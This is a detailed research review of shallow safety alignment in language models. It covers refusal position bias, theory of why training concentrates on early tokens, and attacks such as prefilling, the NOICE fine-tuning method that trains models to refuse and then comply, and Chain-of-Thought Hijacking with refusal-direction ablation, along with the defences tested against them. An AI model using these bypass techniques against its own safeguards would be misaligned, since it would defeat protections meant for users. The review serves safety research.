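Llama-2 and the first Gemma date from 2023 and early 2024, but later work has found much the same pattern in newer models. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, measured a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions in Llama 3.1 8B, falling to about 0.5 later. Even 0.5 is a real difference. In the two-token example, the divergence would be roughly 0.5 if one model gave the refusal token a probability of 75% and the other gave it 25%.

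Refusals still begin in predictable ways. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examined answers to hazardous questions about biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. The large majority of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals began with the same token, and the large majority of Qwen3 8B's began with one of two tokens. Almost no compliant answers began with these tokens.

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had versions of the same two models write a decision to comply or refuse before replying. When the researchers forced the decision to be a refusal, every reply was safe, even before they had trained the models to use this format, so a few early words could still determine the rest of the response.

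The weakness also remains easy to exploit. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 models in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* and found that text placed at the start of the response could get all of them to produce harmful content.

However, the divergence is an imperfect measure of safety because it counts every difference between two models, including style. Bach and colleagues looked at the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, and most were formatting, punctuation and common words. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also found that the first ten or so tokens may hold most of what alignment changes. A simple add-on to the base model's final layer could reproduce nearly all of the difference at those positions. An early peak in the divergence may therefore come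 partly from general assistant training.

Not every kind of safety training produces an early peak. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports that they diverge strongly from the base model throughout the response on safety data, but only a little on general data. Shallowness is therefore common but avoidable, although high divergence late in a response doesn't prove that the model would refuse at that point.

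### Refusals come first in the training examples

The simplest explanation for shallow alignment is that models are rarely trained to refuse late in a response. In the examples that developers use for safety training, refusals nearly always come within the first few tokens, a pattern that Yuan and colleagues (2024) call refusal position bias in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports the same pattern in a sample of 256 examples from one widely used dataset, where most of the examples that contained a refusal began with it and then gave a reason.

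Models trained in this way seldom refuse after the first few words. Yuan and colleagues put 800 queries from six kinds of attack to two Llama 3 models and checked where in each response refusal words appeared. The 8-billion-parameter model produced them within the first five tokens in 478 responses and later in only 2. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the counts were 441 and 2. These figures don't show how many of the other responses were harmful.

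Yuan and colleagues point to two resulting weaknesses that matter for two-phase outputs. First, a model that decides at the start whether to refuse can judge only the request, which may not reveal enough. If the request appears harmless and the danger becomes clear only 300 tokens into the response, the model has decided too early. Second, the model has not learned to refuse once the danger does become clear.

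The usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. In supervised fine-tuning, as Qi and colleagues note, people write the example responses, and it would be unnatural for someone to write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from responses it generates itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no feedback on what to do after one.

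Preference data may add to the problem. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Xuan Qi, Jiahao Qiu and colleagues trained models on preference data with the responses cut off at various points, and found that the differences that mark a response as preferred are often concentrated in its early tokens. If one response refuses at once and the other complies at once, the first few words are enough to tell them apart, so training can succeed without the model learning anything about the later text.

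### How predictable text could weaken the training signal

Many refusals are hundreds of tokens long, and training covers every token. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that the later tokens still teach the model little because a base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun.

They start with a strict definition of autoregressive consistency. For any small number ε, there must be a position t_c after which the base model gives the actual next token a probability of more than 1 − ε:

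P(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁, …, yₜ) > 1 − ε, for all t > t_c

With ε = 0.02, the model must assign each later token a probability above 98%. Any finite response meets this definition if t_c comes after its last token, so the claim is informative only if t_c comes early.

Softmax turns the model's scores for possible tokens into probabilities. Its Jacobian, A, lists how much each probability changes when each score changes slightly. For a token with probability pᵢ, the effect of its own score is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the effect of the score of another token with probability pⱼ is −pᵢpⱼ. At a probability of 50%, a token's own entry is 0.25, but at 98% it is only about 0.02. When a model is already nearly certain of a token, small changes to the scores therefore hardly affect the probabilities.

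To measure the whole table at once, Lyu and colleagues square every entry and add up the squares. They prove that

‖A‖² ≤ 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)² < 2ε

so the overall size of the table, ‖A‖, is less than √(2ε).

Training doesn't change the scores directly. It changes the model's parameters, and these change the scores. Suppose that the sensitivity of the scores to the parameters is never more than some constant C. Multiplying the two effects limits how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to the parameters:

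‖∇P‖ < C√(2ε)

The limit falls tenfold when the uncertainty ε falls a hundredfold. For ε = 0.02, the limit is C × √0.04 = 0.2C. For ε = 0.0002, which means being more than 99.98% sure, it is C × √0.0004 = 0.02C.

In supervised fine-tuning, the training signal from a token is this sensitivity divided by the token's probability. With ε = 0.02, the signal is at most about 0.204C, so late refusal tokens can't change the model much. The same reasoning applies to direct preference optimization, which trains the model on a refusal and a harmful response together. If the later tokens of both responses are highly predictable, they add little to the training signal.

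Lyu and colleagues then extend the result from one training step to many. Each update can make the late predictions slightly less certain, which increases ε. As long as ε stays small, the late signal remains weak and the late predictions stay close to the base model's. Training then mainly changes the predictions for the opening tokens, where the base model was not already likely to refuse.

### How well the theorem fits real models

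Lyu and colleagues checked their assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response. They measured the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to each actual next token. This probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off, as the argument implies, but it settled at around 0.5, well below 0.98.

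With ε = 0.5, the theorem rules out almost nothing. The limit is C × √1 = C, but ‖A‖ is less than 1 for any set of probabilities, so the limit would be C even if the text were completely unpredictable. Lyu and colleagues accept that the data do not literally confirm their assumption and claim only a "soft" version of consistency. They argue that 0.5 is already high for ordinary language, where many different words could come next.

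The soft version is plausible, but it doesn't imply a weak training signal. Supervised fine-tuning pushes each token's score up by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token with a probability near 0 gets a push of nearly 1, and a token at 0.98 gets 0.02. If later tokens have an average probability of 0.5, their average push is also 0.5, which is half the largest possible push. There are also many more later tokens. Qi and colleagues give an example of a refusal 325 tokens long. If its first five tokens each got a push of 1 and the other 320 averaged 0.5, the totals would be 5 and 160. Pushes at different positions partly cancel out, so these totals don't measure what the model learns, but they make it hard to argue that it learns almost nothing from the later tokens.

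The theorem also assumes that the training steps are small enough for the parameters to change only slightly, and that training on the early tokens succeeds. It therefore limits how much the late predictions can change, but it doesn't prove that the early ones change more.

A better explanation may be that the model does learn from later tokens, but only how to continue a refusal. In supervised fine-tuning on refusals, every late token comes after a refusal has already begun, so the model doesn't learn what to do after 100 tokens of a harmful answer, or after 300 tokens of harmless text that is about to become harmful. This is refusal position bias again, and it needs no assumption about near-certainty. The explanation is less convincing for direct preference optimization, where the training data include complete harmful responses. Lyu and colleagues' argument would be most useful there,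 if a version of it held at realistic probabilities.

There is some direct evidence that training signals can concentrate on early tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama-2 model on 100 harmful examples and found that the training signal was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. After six training steps, the attack success rate had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. This experiment removed safety training instead of adding it, but it shows that the effect can occur in a real model without near-certain predictions.

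### Other explanations for shallow alignment

Bach and colleagues instead argue that the training signal weakens with position. Early tokens influence everything after them, while a late token affects only a small part of the training objective and depends on a long context. However, if position alone weakened learning this much, fine-tuning should also struggle to teach other content late in a long response. The high late divergence in *SAVeR$^2$* is also hard to explain this way.

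Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves that the training signal at a position depends on whether the choice of token there changes the expected harm of the finished response. If a response has a 95% chance of ending up harmful whichever token comes next, that position receives no training signal. In ordinary harmful responses, the first few words largely determine that the response will be harmful, so the signal is concentrated there.

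For two-phase outputs, however, Young's result implies that harmfulness may remain undecided until the turn to harmful content, so training on them could produce a strong signal at token 301. But the model would have to encounter such responses in training, and the usual methods seldom provide them.

In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) disagree with Lyu and colleagues, arguing that ordinary fine-tuning spreads its signal over the whole response and so gives too little weight to the early tokens that determine whether the model refuses or complies. Their main evidence is that the training objective treats all positions equally and that fine-tuned models still differ from a safer version of themselves at early positions. But equal weight in the objective doesn't guarantee equal signals, because tokens that the model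 already predicts well produce smaller ones. The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to, but settling the question would require directly comparing the signals at each position.

One measurement by Fu and colleagues is hard to explain by training signals alone. Using 500 harmful examples, they compared Qwen3-0.6B with an identical copy that had extra safety instructions in its prompt. The divergence between the two peaked within the first ten tokens and declined after about the thirtieth, even though both had the same training. Qwen3 had already gone through some safety training, which may itself have acted mainly on the first tokens, so the instructions could simply have activated that existing behavior. But the result would also make sense if the course of a response is most open at its start. Anything that affects that course, whether training or a prompt, would then have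 its largest effect there.

### How a response can turn harmful inside a refusal

If autoregressive consistency helps a refusal continue, it should also help harmful text continue, wherever that text begins. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and letting the model continue. In more than 75% of cases, the aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B did not return to refusing.

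The table gives the results for two versions of Llama-2 that received further training. One was trained on more ordinary refusals. The other was trained to recover from a harmful opening, a method Qi and colleagues proposed for making alignment deeper.

| Length of harmful passage | Ordinary training, passage at the start | Ordinary training, passage inside a refusal | Deeper training, passage at the start | Deeper training, passage inside a refusal |
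|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 75.3% | 76.6% | 3.8% | 18.4% |
| 50 tokens | 80.4% | 80.4% | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| 75 tokens | 81.6% | 83.6% | 13.2% | 27.6% |
| 100 tokens | 84.3% | 85.8% | 20.9% | 34.3% |

With ordinary training, a refusal before the harmful passage gave no measurable protection, which suggests that the most recent text mattered much more than the opening.

Deeper training helped in both positions, but it helped less when the passage came inside a refusal. For a 25-token passage, the attack succeeded almost five times as often inside a refusal as at the start. The model had learned to recover from harmful text at the start of a response, and this carried over only partly to harmful text later on. Depth is therefore only part of the problem, because a model would need to recover from harmful text wherever it appears. Lyu and colleagues got much lower attack success rates by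 training on passages inserted throughout a refusal.

However, they counted an attack as successful whenever the next 50 tokens contained nothing from a list of refusal expressions, so a response that drifted into harmless or useless text would also count. As noted earlier, judges that only look for refusal words can greatly exaggerate success. The comparisons between columns are probably more reliable than the rates themselves.

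More importantly, the researchers supplied the harmful passage. The experiment therefore shows what happens after a response becomes harmful, but doesn't measure how often a model would start writing harmful content on its own.

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Shallow to Deep*, offer a different reason why models fail to recover. They trained a probe on the aligned Llama-2-7B model to tell harmful requests from safe ones at the end of the request, and it was over 98% accurate there. When they forced the model to begin a compliant response and applied the same probe to later positions, the probe's accuracy fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing. They conclude that the model loses track of the harmful intent as it writes.

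This resembles Wu and colleagues' idea of fading attention, but here the change appears within a few words. A simpler explanation for the evidence is that the model stores the same information differently at different positions, so a probe trained at one position can fail at another. Zhou and colleagues' own defence uses a second probe, trained to recognise intent at many positions, which makes sense only if some of the information is still present.

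Consistency also has limits. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, gave Llama, Gemma and Qwen models harmful requests that broke off mid-sentence. All the instruction-trained models produced harmful content more often for these than for complete requests. When they refused, they usually finished the sentence first. The end of a sentence thus seems to be a natural point for a model to change course, even after it has written something harmful.

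Kim and colleagues also tested whether ending a sentence helps cause the refusal. When they strengthened the activity of neurons associated with sentence endings, the models refused sooner and produced less harmful text. Strengthening it further led to fewer refusals and more unrelated text. This is only limited evidence of a causal role, but it suggests that the tendency to continue is strongest within a sentence. If the same holds for switches from harmless to harmful text, two-phase outputs should usually turn harmful at a sentence or paragraph break.

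### What shallow alignment predicts for two-phase outputs

If alignment is shallow, a model should be less likely to refuse when its response turns harmful than at the start. A turn at token 301, for example, comes long after the positions where the aligned and base models differ most. But the measurements behind this prediction come from responses that were harmful from the beginning. To test it on responses that open harmlessly, researchers would need to compare the two models at the point where the harmful content begins.

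Varying the length of the harmless opening could help to distinguish shallow alignment from Wu and colleagues' hypothesis of fading attention. If safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens, even a short opening should remove most of the protection, and extending it from 256 to 512 tokens should make little difference. If fading attention is the cause, the protection should keep weakening as the opening gets longer. Wu and colleagues found a higher success rate with 512 tokens, which seems to support fading attention, but their comparison changed more than the length of the opening, so it can't show which explanation is right.

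Neither a weaker tendency to refuse nor autoregressive consistency explains why the response turns from harmless to harmful. Lyu and colleagues measure the danger at a given point by comparing the probability that the model continues with harmful text to the probability that it refuses. In a two-phase output, the model can also continue the harmless text. Suppose that at token 301 the probabilities are 90% for more harmless text, 8% for harmful text and 2% for a refusal. Harmful text is four times as likely as a refusal, but the model will still continue the harmless text 90% of the time.

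Something has to shift probability from the first option to the second. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, the researchers did this by inserting harmful text. In Sugar-Coated Poison, an instruction in the prompt does it, and moving on to the harmful task is then consistent with the prompt and response taken together. Autoregressive consistency could therefore explain a response that stays harmless as well as one that turns harmful. To make a useful prediction, it would have to specify how strongly the prompt's instruction and the text already written each affect the next token. Lyu and colleagues' experiment doesn't separate these two effects, because it uses openly harmful requests and puts the harmful text directly into the response.

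## Refusals followed by compliance

In Sugar-Coated Poison, an instruction in the prompt makes the model switch to harmful content. An attacker who can fine-tune a model can instead train it to make this switch. Several developers have sold fine-tuning as an online service, which lets customers change a model's behavior by supplying training examples, without receiving its parameters.

*No, of course I can!* (Kazdan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes NOICE, a fine-tuning attack that trains models to continue responding after a refusal. When given a harmful request, the fine-tuned models usually refused on safety grounds, then often complied.

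Developers screen the examples that customers upload, so the training data had to look harmless. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 10% of the NOICE data, the same share as for an ordinary instruction dataset, compared with 90% of an openly harmful dataset.

### Two ways for a response to become harmful

When a model receives a harmful request, it can refuse and then produce harmful content, or it can produce harmful content without refusing first. Kazdan and colleagues add up the two possibilities:

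P(harm | request) = P(harm | refusal) × P(refusal) + P(harm | no refusal) × P(no refusal)

All the probabilities on the right-hand side are also conditional on a harmful request. The first product is the share of responses that begin with a refusal and then turn harmful. The second is the share that are harmful without an initial refusal.

In a safety-trained model both products are small, because the model usually refuses and harmful content rarely follows a refusal. Earlier fine-tuning attacks with harmless-looking data raised P(no refusal). One gave the model an obedient persona, and another taught it to open by agreeing. Because alignment is often shallow, the model would then usually go on to answer. NOICE leaves the refusal rate almost unchanged and raises P(harm | refusal) instead.

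The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on 300 requests from HEx-PHI, with GPT-4o as the judge. The "calculated" column contains the formula's result for the three columns before it.

| Version of the model | Refusal rate | Harm after a refusal | Harm without a refusal | Calculated ASR | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 90.7% | 3.7% | 87.0% | 11% | 8.7% |
| Trained to open by agreeing | 13.0% | 3.0% | 86.3% | 75% | 56% |
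| Trained to adopt an obedient persona | 17.3% | 5.0% | 87.3% | 73% | 73% |
| NOICE | 85.7% | 65.0% | 87.3% | 68% | 56% |
| Trained on openly harmful data | 3.7% | 78.0% | 97.3% | 97% | 96% |

For the original model, the calculation is 0.037 × 0.907 + 0.87 × 0.093, or about 0.11. For NOICE, it is 0.65 × 0.857 + 0.873 × 0.143, or about 0.68. Most of the harm in the NOICE total comes from responses that refuse first, which the first product (0.56) represents. A safety test that only counted refusals would make the NOICE model look nearly as safe as the original.

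The formula is always true, so the gap between the calculated 68% and the measured 56% must come from how the researchers estimated its parts. They estimated the two harm rates with prefills, placing a refusal or an agreement at the start of every response and letting the model continue. A prefilled refusal can differ in wording from one the model would write itself. The prefilled refusals also cover all 300 requests, whereas the model's own refusals cover only the requests it refused, which may be the ones it is least likely to fulfil.

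The measured rates alone show that NOICE produced many two-phase outputs. The model opened 14.3% of its responses without refusing. Even if all of those were harmful, they would account for only 14.3 points of the 56% ASR. At least about 42% of all responses must therefore have begun with a refusal and then turned harmful, which is about half of the responses that began with a refusal. This estimate assumes that the refusal rate and the ASR describe the same set of responses, but it doesn't depend on the prefills.

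### Defences that force a safe opening

If an attack mainly changes how responses begin, a developer can block it by controlling the beginning. Kazdan and colleagues tested two ways to do this. In one, the Aligned Model Defense, a safety-trained model writes the first 15 tokens, usually about a sentence, and the fine-tuned model writes the rest. The safety-trained model can be the original model from before fine-tuning.

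The Forced Refusal Defense starts the response to every harmful request with a stock refusal. It would need a perfect detector of harmful requests, which doesn't exist, so the researchers added the refusals by hand. They meant it as a test of how the attacks work and don't recommend it as a practical defence.

Forcing a refusal sets P(refusal) to 1, so the attack success rate (ASR) depends only on P(harm | refusal). The two earlier attacks on Llama 3 8B then have an ASR of 3% to 5%. NOICE has an ASR of 65%, higher than its 56% without any defence. The NOICE model has learned to begin with a refusal, so forcing one can help the attacker.

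The Aligned Model Defense gave a similar picture on three models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B:

| Attack | ASR with no defence | ASR when an aligned model writes the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to open by agreeing | 37–79% | 10–27% |
| Trained to adopt an obedient persona | 49–73% | 14–21% |
| NOICE | 35–66% | 29–60% |
| Trained on openly harmful data | 96–98% | 72–84% |

The formula can be used to check the explanation. With the defence in place, the refusal rate should be that of the original Llama model, 90.7%, regardless of the attack. Putting that number into the formula gives an ASR of 11% for the model trained to agree and 13% for the one with the obedient persona, close to the measured rates of 10% and 14%. The formula therefore accounts well for the defence's success against the earlier attacks.

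It is less accurate for NOICE, giving 67% when the measured rate was 48%. This may be because NOICE works best after a formulaic refusal, and the original model's refusals vary more than the stock phrase used to estimate P(harm | refusal). Kazdan and colleagues make a related point in explaining why forced refusals sometimes raised the ASR.

Letting the aligned model write more than 15 tokens would protect more of the response, but it would also replace more of the text that the customer fine-tuned the model to write. If the aligned model wrote the whole response, the customer would get no benefit from fine-tuning. And if the fine-tuned model still takes over straight after a refusal, it does so at the point where NOICE has the most effect.

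Another kind of defence penalises changes to the first few tokens of the model's output during fine-tuning. NOICE still reached an ASR of 59% against it, compared with 6% to 24% for the other attacks Kazdan and colleagues tried. However, *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) reports an ASR of 92% on Llama-2-7B against a similar defence, with an attack that removes the model's general tendency to refuse. Protecting the opening tokens is therefore a weaker defence than the results for the two earlier attacks suggest, even against attacks that produce no refusal.

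Larger models were not clearly more resistant to NOICE. Among Llama models, the ASR without defences was 24% at 1 billion parameters, 36% at 3 billion, 56% at 8 billion and 53% at 70 billion. These models come from different releases, so size isn't the only difference between them. Across three sizes of Gemma 2, the rate was between 28% and 35%.

### GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku

Kazdan and colleagues also tested NOICE on commercial fine-tuning services. On GPT-4o, the ASR rose from 8.6% to 57%. On Claude 3 Haiku, which they fine-tuned through Amazon's cloud service, it rose from 1.3% to 72%.

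The earlier attacks failed on GPT-4o. Training the model to agree gave an ASR of 6%, and the obedient persona gave 1.3%, both below the rate for the original model. OpenAI blocked the openly harmful data. Kazdan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI moderates fine-tuned models more strictly. If so, the NOICE responses also got through that moderation, perhaps because refusal wording can mislead guard models.

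Both results are now historical. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists April 20, 2026 as the date Claude 3 Haiku was retired from the platforms Anthropic runs, although Amazon sets its own dates. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide now lists only GPT-4.1 models for this type of training.

The researchers told OpenAI and Anthropic about the attack before publishing it. According to the conference version of *No, of Course I Can!* (Kazdan, Puri and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI paid a $2,000 bounty and Anthropic acknowledged the vulnerability. There is little public evidence of what either company changed as a result.

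After a fine-tuning job finishes, OpenAI tests the model in 13 safety categories and blocks deployment if too many examples fail in any of them. It is also closing the fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. The closure will prevent ordinary customers from using fine-tuning to attack OpenAI's models, but OpenAI gives no safety reason for it and doesn't connect the tests or the closure to NOICE.

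NOICE still worked on OpenAI's service after Kazdan and colleagues made it public. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) re-created eight published attacks through that service, including NOICE. They confirmed that each attack succeeded and report that all of them evaded existing defences.

An attacked model can look fairly safe in a standard test. In the version of NOICE that Egler and colleagues used, the harmful behaviour depended on a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) that also appeared in training, so a tester who leaves out that prompt may miss the problem.

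Egler and colleagues therefore had an AI agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, investigate each fine-tuning job before deployment. The agent could read the training data, question both the original and fine-tuned models, and adapt its tests to what it found. For NOICE, it worked out from the data that the model was learning to acknowledge safety concerns and then answer anyway.

Across all eight attacks, the agent caught 56.2% of the harmful jobs at a false positive rate of 1%. The false positive rate comes from 100 audits of only five harmless models, so it means a single false alarm and could easily be different for a real service's customers. An attacker who could submit several jobs would also have a good chance of getting one through.

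### Starting a refusal and finishing one

Researchers had already found that a fine-tuned model may be unable to finish a refusal, even if nobody trained it to refuse before complying. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) divides a refusal into three stages, in which the model recognises the request as harmful, opens with a refusal, and completes the response without adding anything unsafe.

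They fine-tuned one version of Llama-2-7B, now a very old model, on a few openly harmful examples and another on a few examples that gave it an obedient persona. They then forced both versions to begin their responses with refusals of various lengths, taken from the original model. They used a guard model, Llama Guard 2, to classify whether the rest of each response was safe.

Leong and colleagues report a normalised unsafe rate, which is the number of unsafe responses with a forced refusal divided by the number without one. A rate of 50% means that forced refusals halved the number of unsafe responses. The rate remained around 50% even with 50 tokens of refusal. The version with the persona did worse than the one trained on openly harmful examples. A system prompt that encouraged safe behaviour helped only a little.

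This is hard to reconcile with the results for Llama 3 8B, where the obedient persona gave an ASR of 73% without a forced refusal and 5% with one, a normalised rate of only 7%. The two studies used different models, training sets and judges, any of which could explain the difference. The judge is the least likely explanation, because a guard model misled by refusal wording would have made Leong and colleagues' rate too low, not too high. The persona attack seems to affect only the opening in some cases and more of the response in others, so a defence that controls the opening can't be relied on to stop it.

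Leong and colleagues also tested whether the attacked models still recognised harmful requests. They trained probes on the original model's hidden states and applied them to the two fine-tuned versions. The signal of harmfulness dropped sharply in the upper layers of the version trained on openly harmful examples, but in the version with the persona it stayed about as clear as in the original.

A model can therefore detect that a request is harmful and still fail to complete a refusal. This counts against explanations in which a response turns harmful only because the model no longer detects the harm. But the probes use hidden states from the end of the request, so they don't rule out that the signal fades while the model is writing.

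### What this means for attacks that use only a prompt

NOICE requires access to fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters, so the rates of 57% and 72% don't indicate how often a prompt alone could make the ordinary GPT-4o or Claude 3 Haiku refuse and then comply.

The figures for Llama 3 8B before fine-tuning are more relevant. When its response began with a refusal, it went on to produce harmful content only 3.7% of the time, compared with 87% when the response began with an agreement. So for plain harmful requests, a refusal usually prevented harmful content, even though the researchers had supplied the refusal. A prompt-only attack that leads to a refusal first would have to make the model comply afterwards through the prompt's wording. Some AutoDAN prompts did so on older models, as He and colleagues found. Kazdan and colleagues didn't measure P(harm | refusal) for jailbreak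 prompts, and it could be much higher than 3.7%.

NOICE shows that the barrier to complying after a refusal depends on a learned pattern, in which the refused help rarely follows. Fine-tuning can replace that pattern with one in which the model refuses and then answers. Autoregressive consistency then no longer protects the response, because compliance has become the expected continuation.

The 87% figure is less useful for attacks such as Sugar-Coated Poison, in which the harmless opening isn't a refusal. In the formula, those responses count as "no refusal", but the 87% comes from responses that began by agreeing to a harmful request, not from ones that began with harmless text such as security advice. To apply the formula to these attacks, researchers would have to split "no refusal" into agreement and harmless text, and measure how often harm follows each.

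## How long harmless reasoning can weaken refusal

A request for step-by-step work can lead a model to write a long harmless passage that contains no refusal. If the last step calls for harmful content, the model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written (autoregressive consistency) can also make it more likely to produce that content, as it does in a model fine-tuned with NOICE. Reasoning models do much of their step-by-step work in their chain of thought, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens before the answer begins.

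In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a jailbreak in which the model solves a long harmless puzzle and then answers a harmful request. They attribute its success to refusal dilution, a proposed effect in which the refusal signal weakens as harmless reasoning accumulates. The attack succeeded on almost every request they tried, but it's much less clear that the length of the reasoning was responsible. Reasoning can also strengthen refusal, depending on the model and the topic of the reasoning.

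### Chain-of-Thought Hijacking

In a pilot study, Zhao and colleagues gave s1-32B, an open reasoning model, 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. When they cut the reasoning down to a short placeholder, the model complied with 27% of them. It complied with 51% when it reasoned at its natural length, and with 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason longer.

These differences are too large to be due to chance, but the last condition changed the instruction as well as the length. Encouraging a model to work through a request step by step could make it more willing to answer, regardless of how many tokens it writes. The pilot also seems not to have included a puzzle, so the extra reasoning was presumably about the harmful request itself.

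The researchers then tested the full attack on four commercial models from 2025, using 100 HarmBench requests and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. They also re-ran three earlier attacks on reasoning models, and the table compares the ASR of all four attacks on each model.

| Model | Mousetrap | H-CoT | AutoRAN | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | 60% | 69% | 99% |
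| o4-mini | 25% | 65% | 47% | 94% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 60% | 66% | 61% | 100% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 22% | 11% | 5% | 94% |

The gap was widest on Claude 4 Sonnet, which had resisted the earlier attacks best. The attack also reached 100% on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and Seed 1.6 Thinking. All eight models date from 2025. Zhao and colleagues told OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI about the attack before publishing it. Several developers were evaluating fixes, so current systems may respond differently.

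An automated process refined the prompts against each target, using the target's earlier responses. A rate of 99% therefore probably means that the process found a working prompt for 99 of the 100 requests, not that a typical prompt works 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, for example, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 97% of the time. Refining prompts with short puzzles in the same way, with the same number of attempts, would have shown how much the long reasoning added to the success rate.

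Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the judge and one of the targets, which adds some uncertainty to the results. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can over- or underestimate refusal. The GPT-5 response they print as an example of a successful attack would give little practical help to someone who wanted to cause harm, so success rates might be lower with a stricter judge.

### The refusal direction in a reasoning model

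To find out why the attack works, Zhao and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model with 40 layers. They first averaged its hidden states over a set of harmful instructions and over a set of harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a refusal direction, which they scaled to length 1:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The refusal component of a hidden state h is its projection on this direction:

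R = h · v

Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), R = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. If h = (1, −0.5) instead, R = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, a much weaker refusal signal.

Researchers can also remove the component and leave the rest of the hidden state alone, which is known as ablating the direction:

h′ = h − R v

In the first example, h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Its refusal component is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

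Each layer and token position gives a slightly different direction. Zhao and colleagues chose the one whose removal reduced refusals most, which came from layer 25. Removing it raised the ASR on harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it while the model handled harmless requests reduced the share it answered from 94% to 1%.

The direction strongly influences refusal in Qwen3-14B, but it may be less dominant in other reasoning models. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open reasoning models and found that ablating such directions increased harmful compliance less reliably than in models without a chain of thought. Ablation also noticeably damaged the models' general abilities.

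Even where ablation works well, it shows only that removing the signal leads to compliance. To explain the puzzle attack, Zhao and colleagues also had to show that long harmless reasoning weakens the signal.

### Reasoning lengths from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens

They tested this by giving Qwen3-14B a puzzle with a harmless instruction, a harmful one, or a harmful one with an older jailbreak added. The model's reasoning about the puzzle was about 47,000 tokens long. They then cut text from the middle of the reasoning to make versions of about 1,000, 3,000, 11,000, 21,000 and 31,000 tokens. Because the prompt stayed the same, this was a much cleaner test of length than the pilot.

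For both kinds of harmful instruction, the refusal component fell as the reasoning got longer, and it fell most in the late layers. It changed little for harmless instructions, so the fall wasn't just a general effect of longer text. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, showed a similar but weaker pattern over a shorter range, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

This is the best evidence for refusal dilution, but Zhao and colleagues measured the refusal signal at the last token of the puzzle-solving, before the model reasons about the instruction itself and answers. The signal could be low there only because the model is still working on the puzzle, and it might recover once the model turns to the request. The measurement would also miss a refusal cliff, which is a sharp fall in the signal at the last tokens of reasoning.

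The experiment doesn't connect these readings to behaviour either, because it didn't record how often the model complied at each length. Zhao and colleagues did compare the refusal component between successful and failed attacks, but they measured it at the end of the finished response, when a low component could be a result of complying instead of its cause.

### Attention to the harmful request

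Zhao and colleagues think that the signal weakens because the model attends less to the harmful request. To measure this, they defined an attention ratio for each attention head:

attention ratio = Σ αₜ over the harmful instruction / Σ αₜ over the puzzle

Here αₜ is the attention weight that the head gives to token t, and both sums cover only tokens in the prompt. A general decline in attention to the prompt would reduce both sums and largely cancel out in the ratio. The ratio is therefore more informative than the attention weights behind Defense Threshold Decay, which can fall just because the text gets longer.

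The average ratio of attention on the harmful instruction to attention on the puzzle fell from 0.190 after 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 after 4,000. The instruction's share of the combined attention thus fell from about 16.0% to 13.6%. This change is modest, and the span from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens is less than a tenth of the range over which the researchers measured the refusal component.

The ratio can also fall because attention to the puzzle rises. A model needs the clues to solve the puzzle, and it could attend more to them without attending any less to the harmful instruction.

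Zhao and colleagues then tested whether particular heads were responsible. They selected 60 heads in layers 15 to 35 whose attention ratios fell most clearly as the reasoning got longer. Removing six of these heads weakened the refusal component more than removing six randomly chosen heads. The effect was also stronger for selected heads in layers 15 to 23 than for those in later layers.

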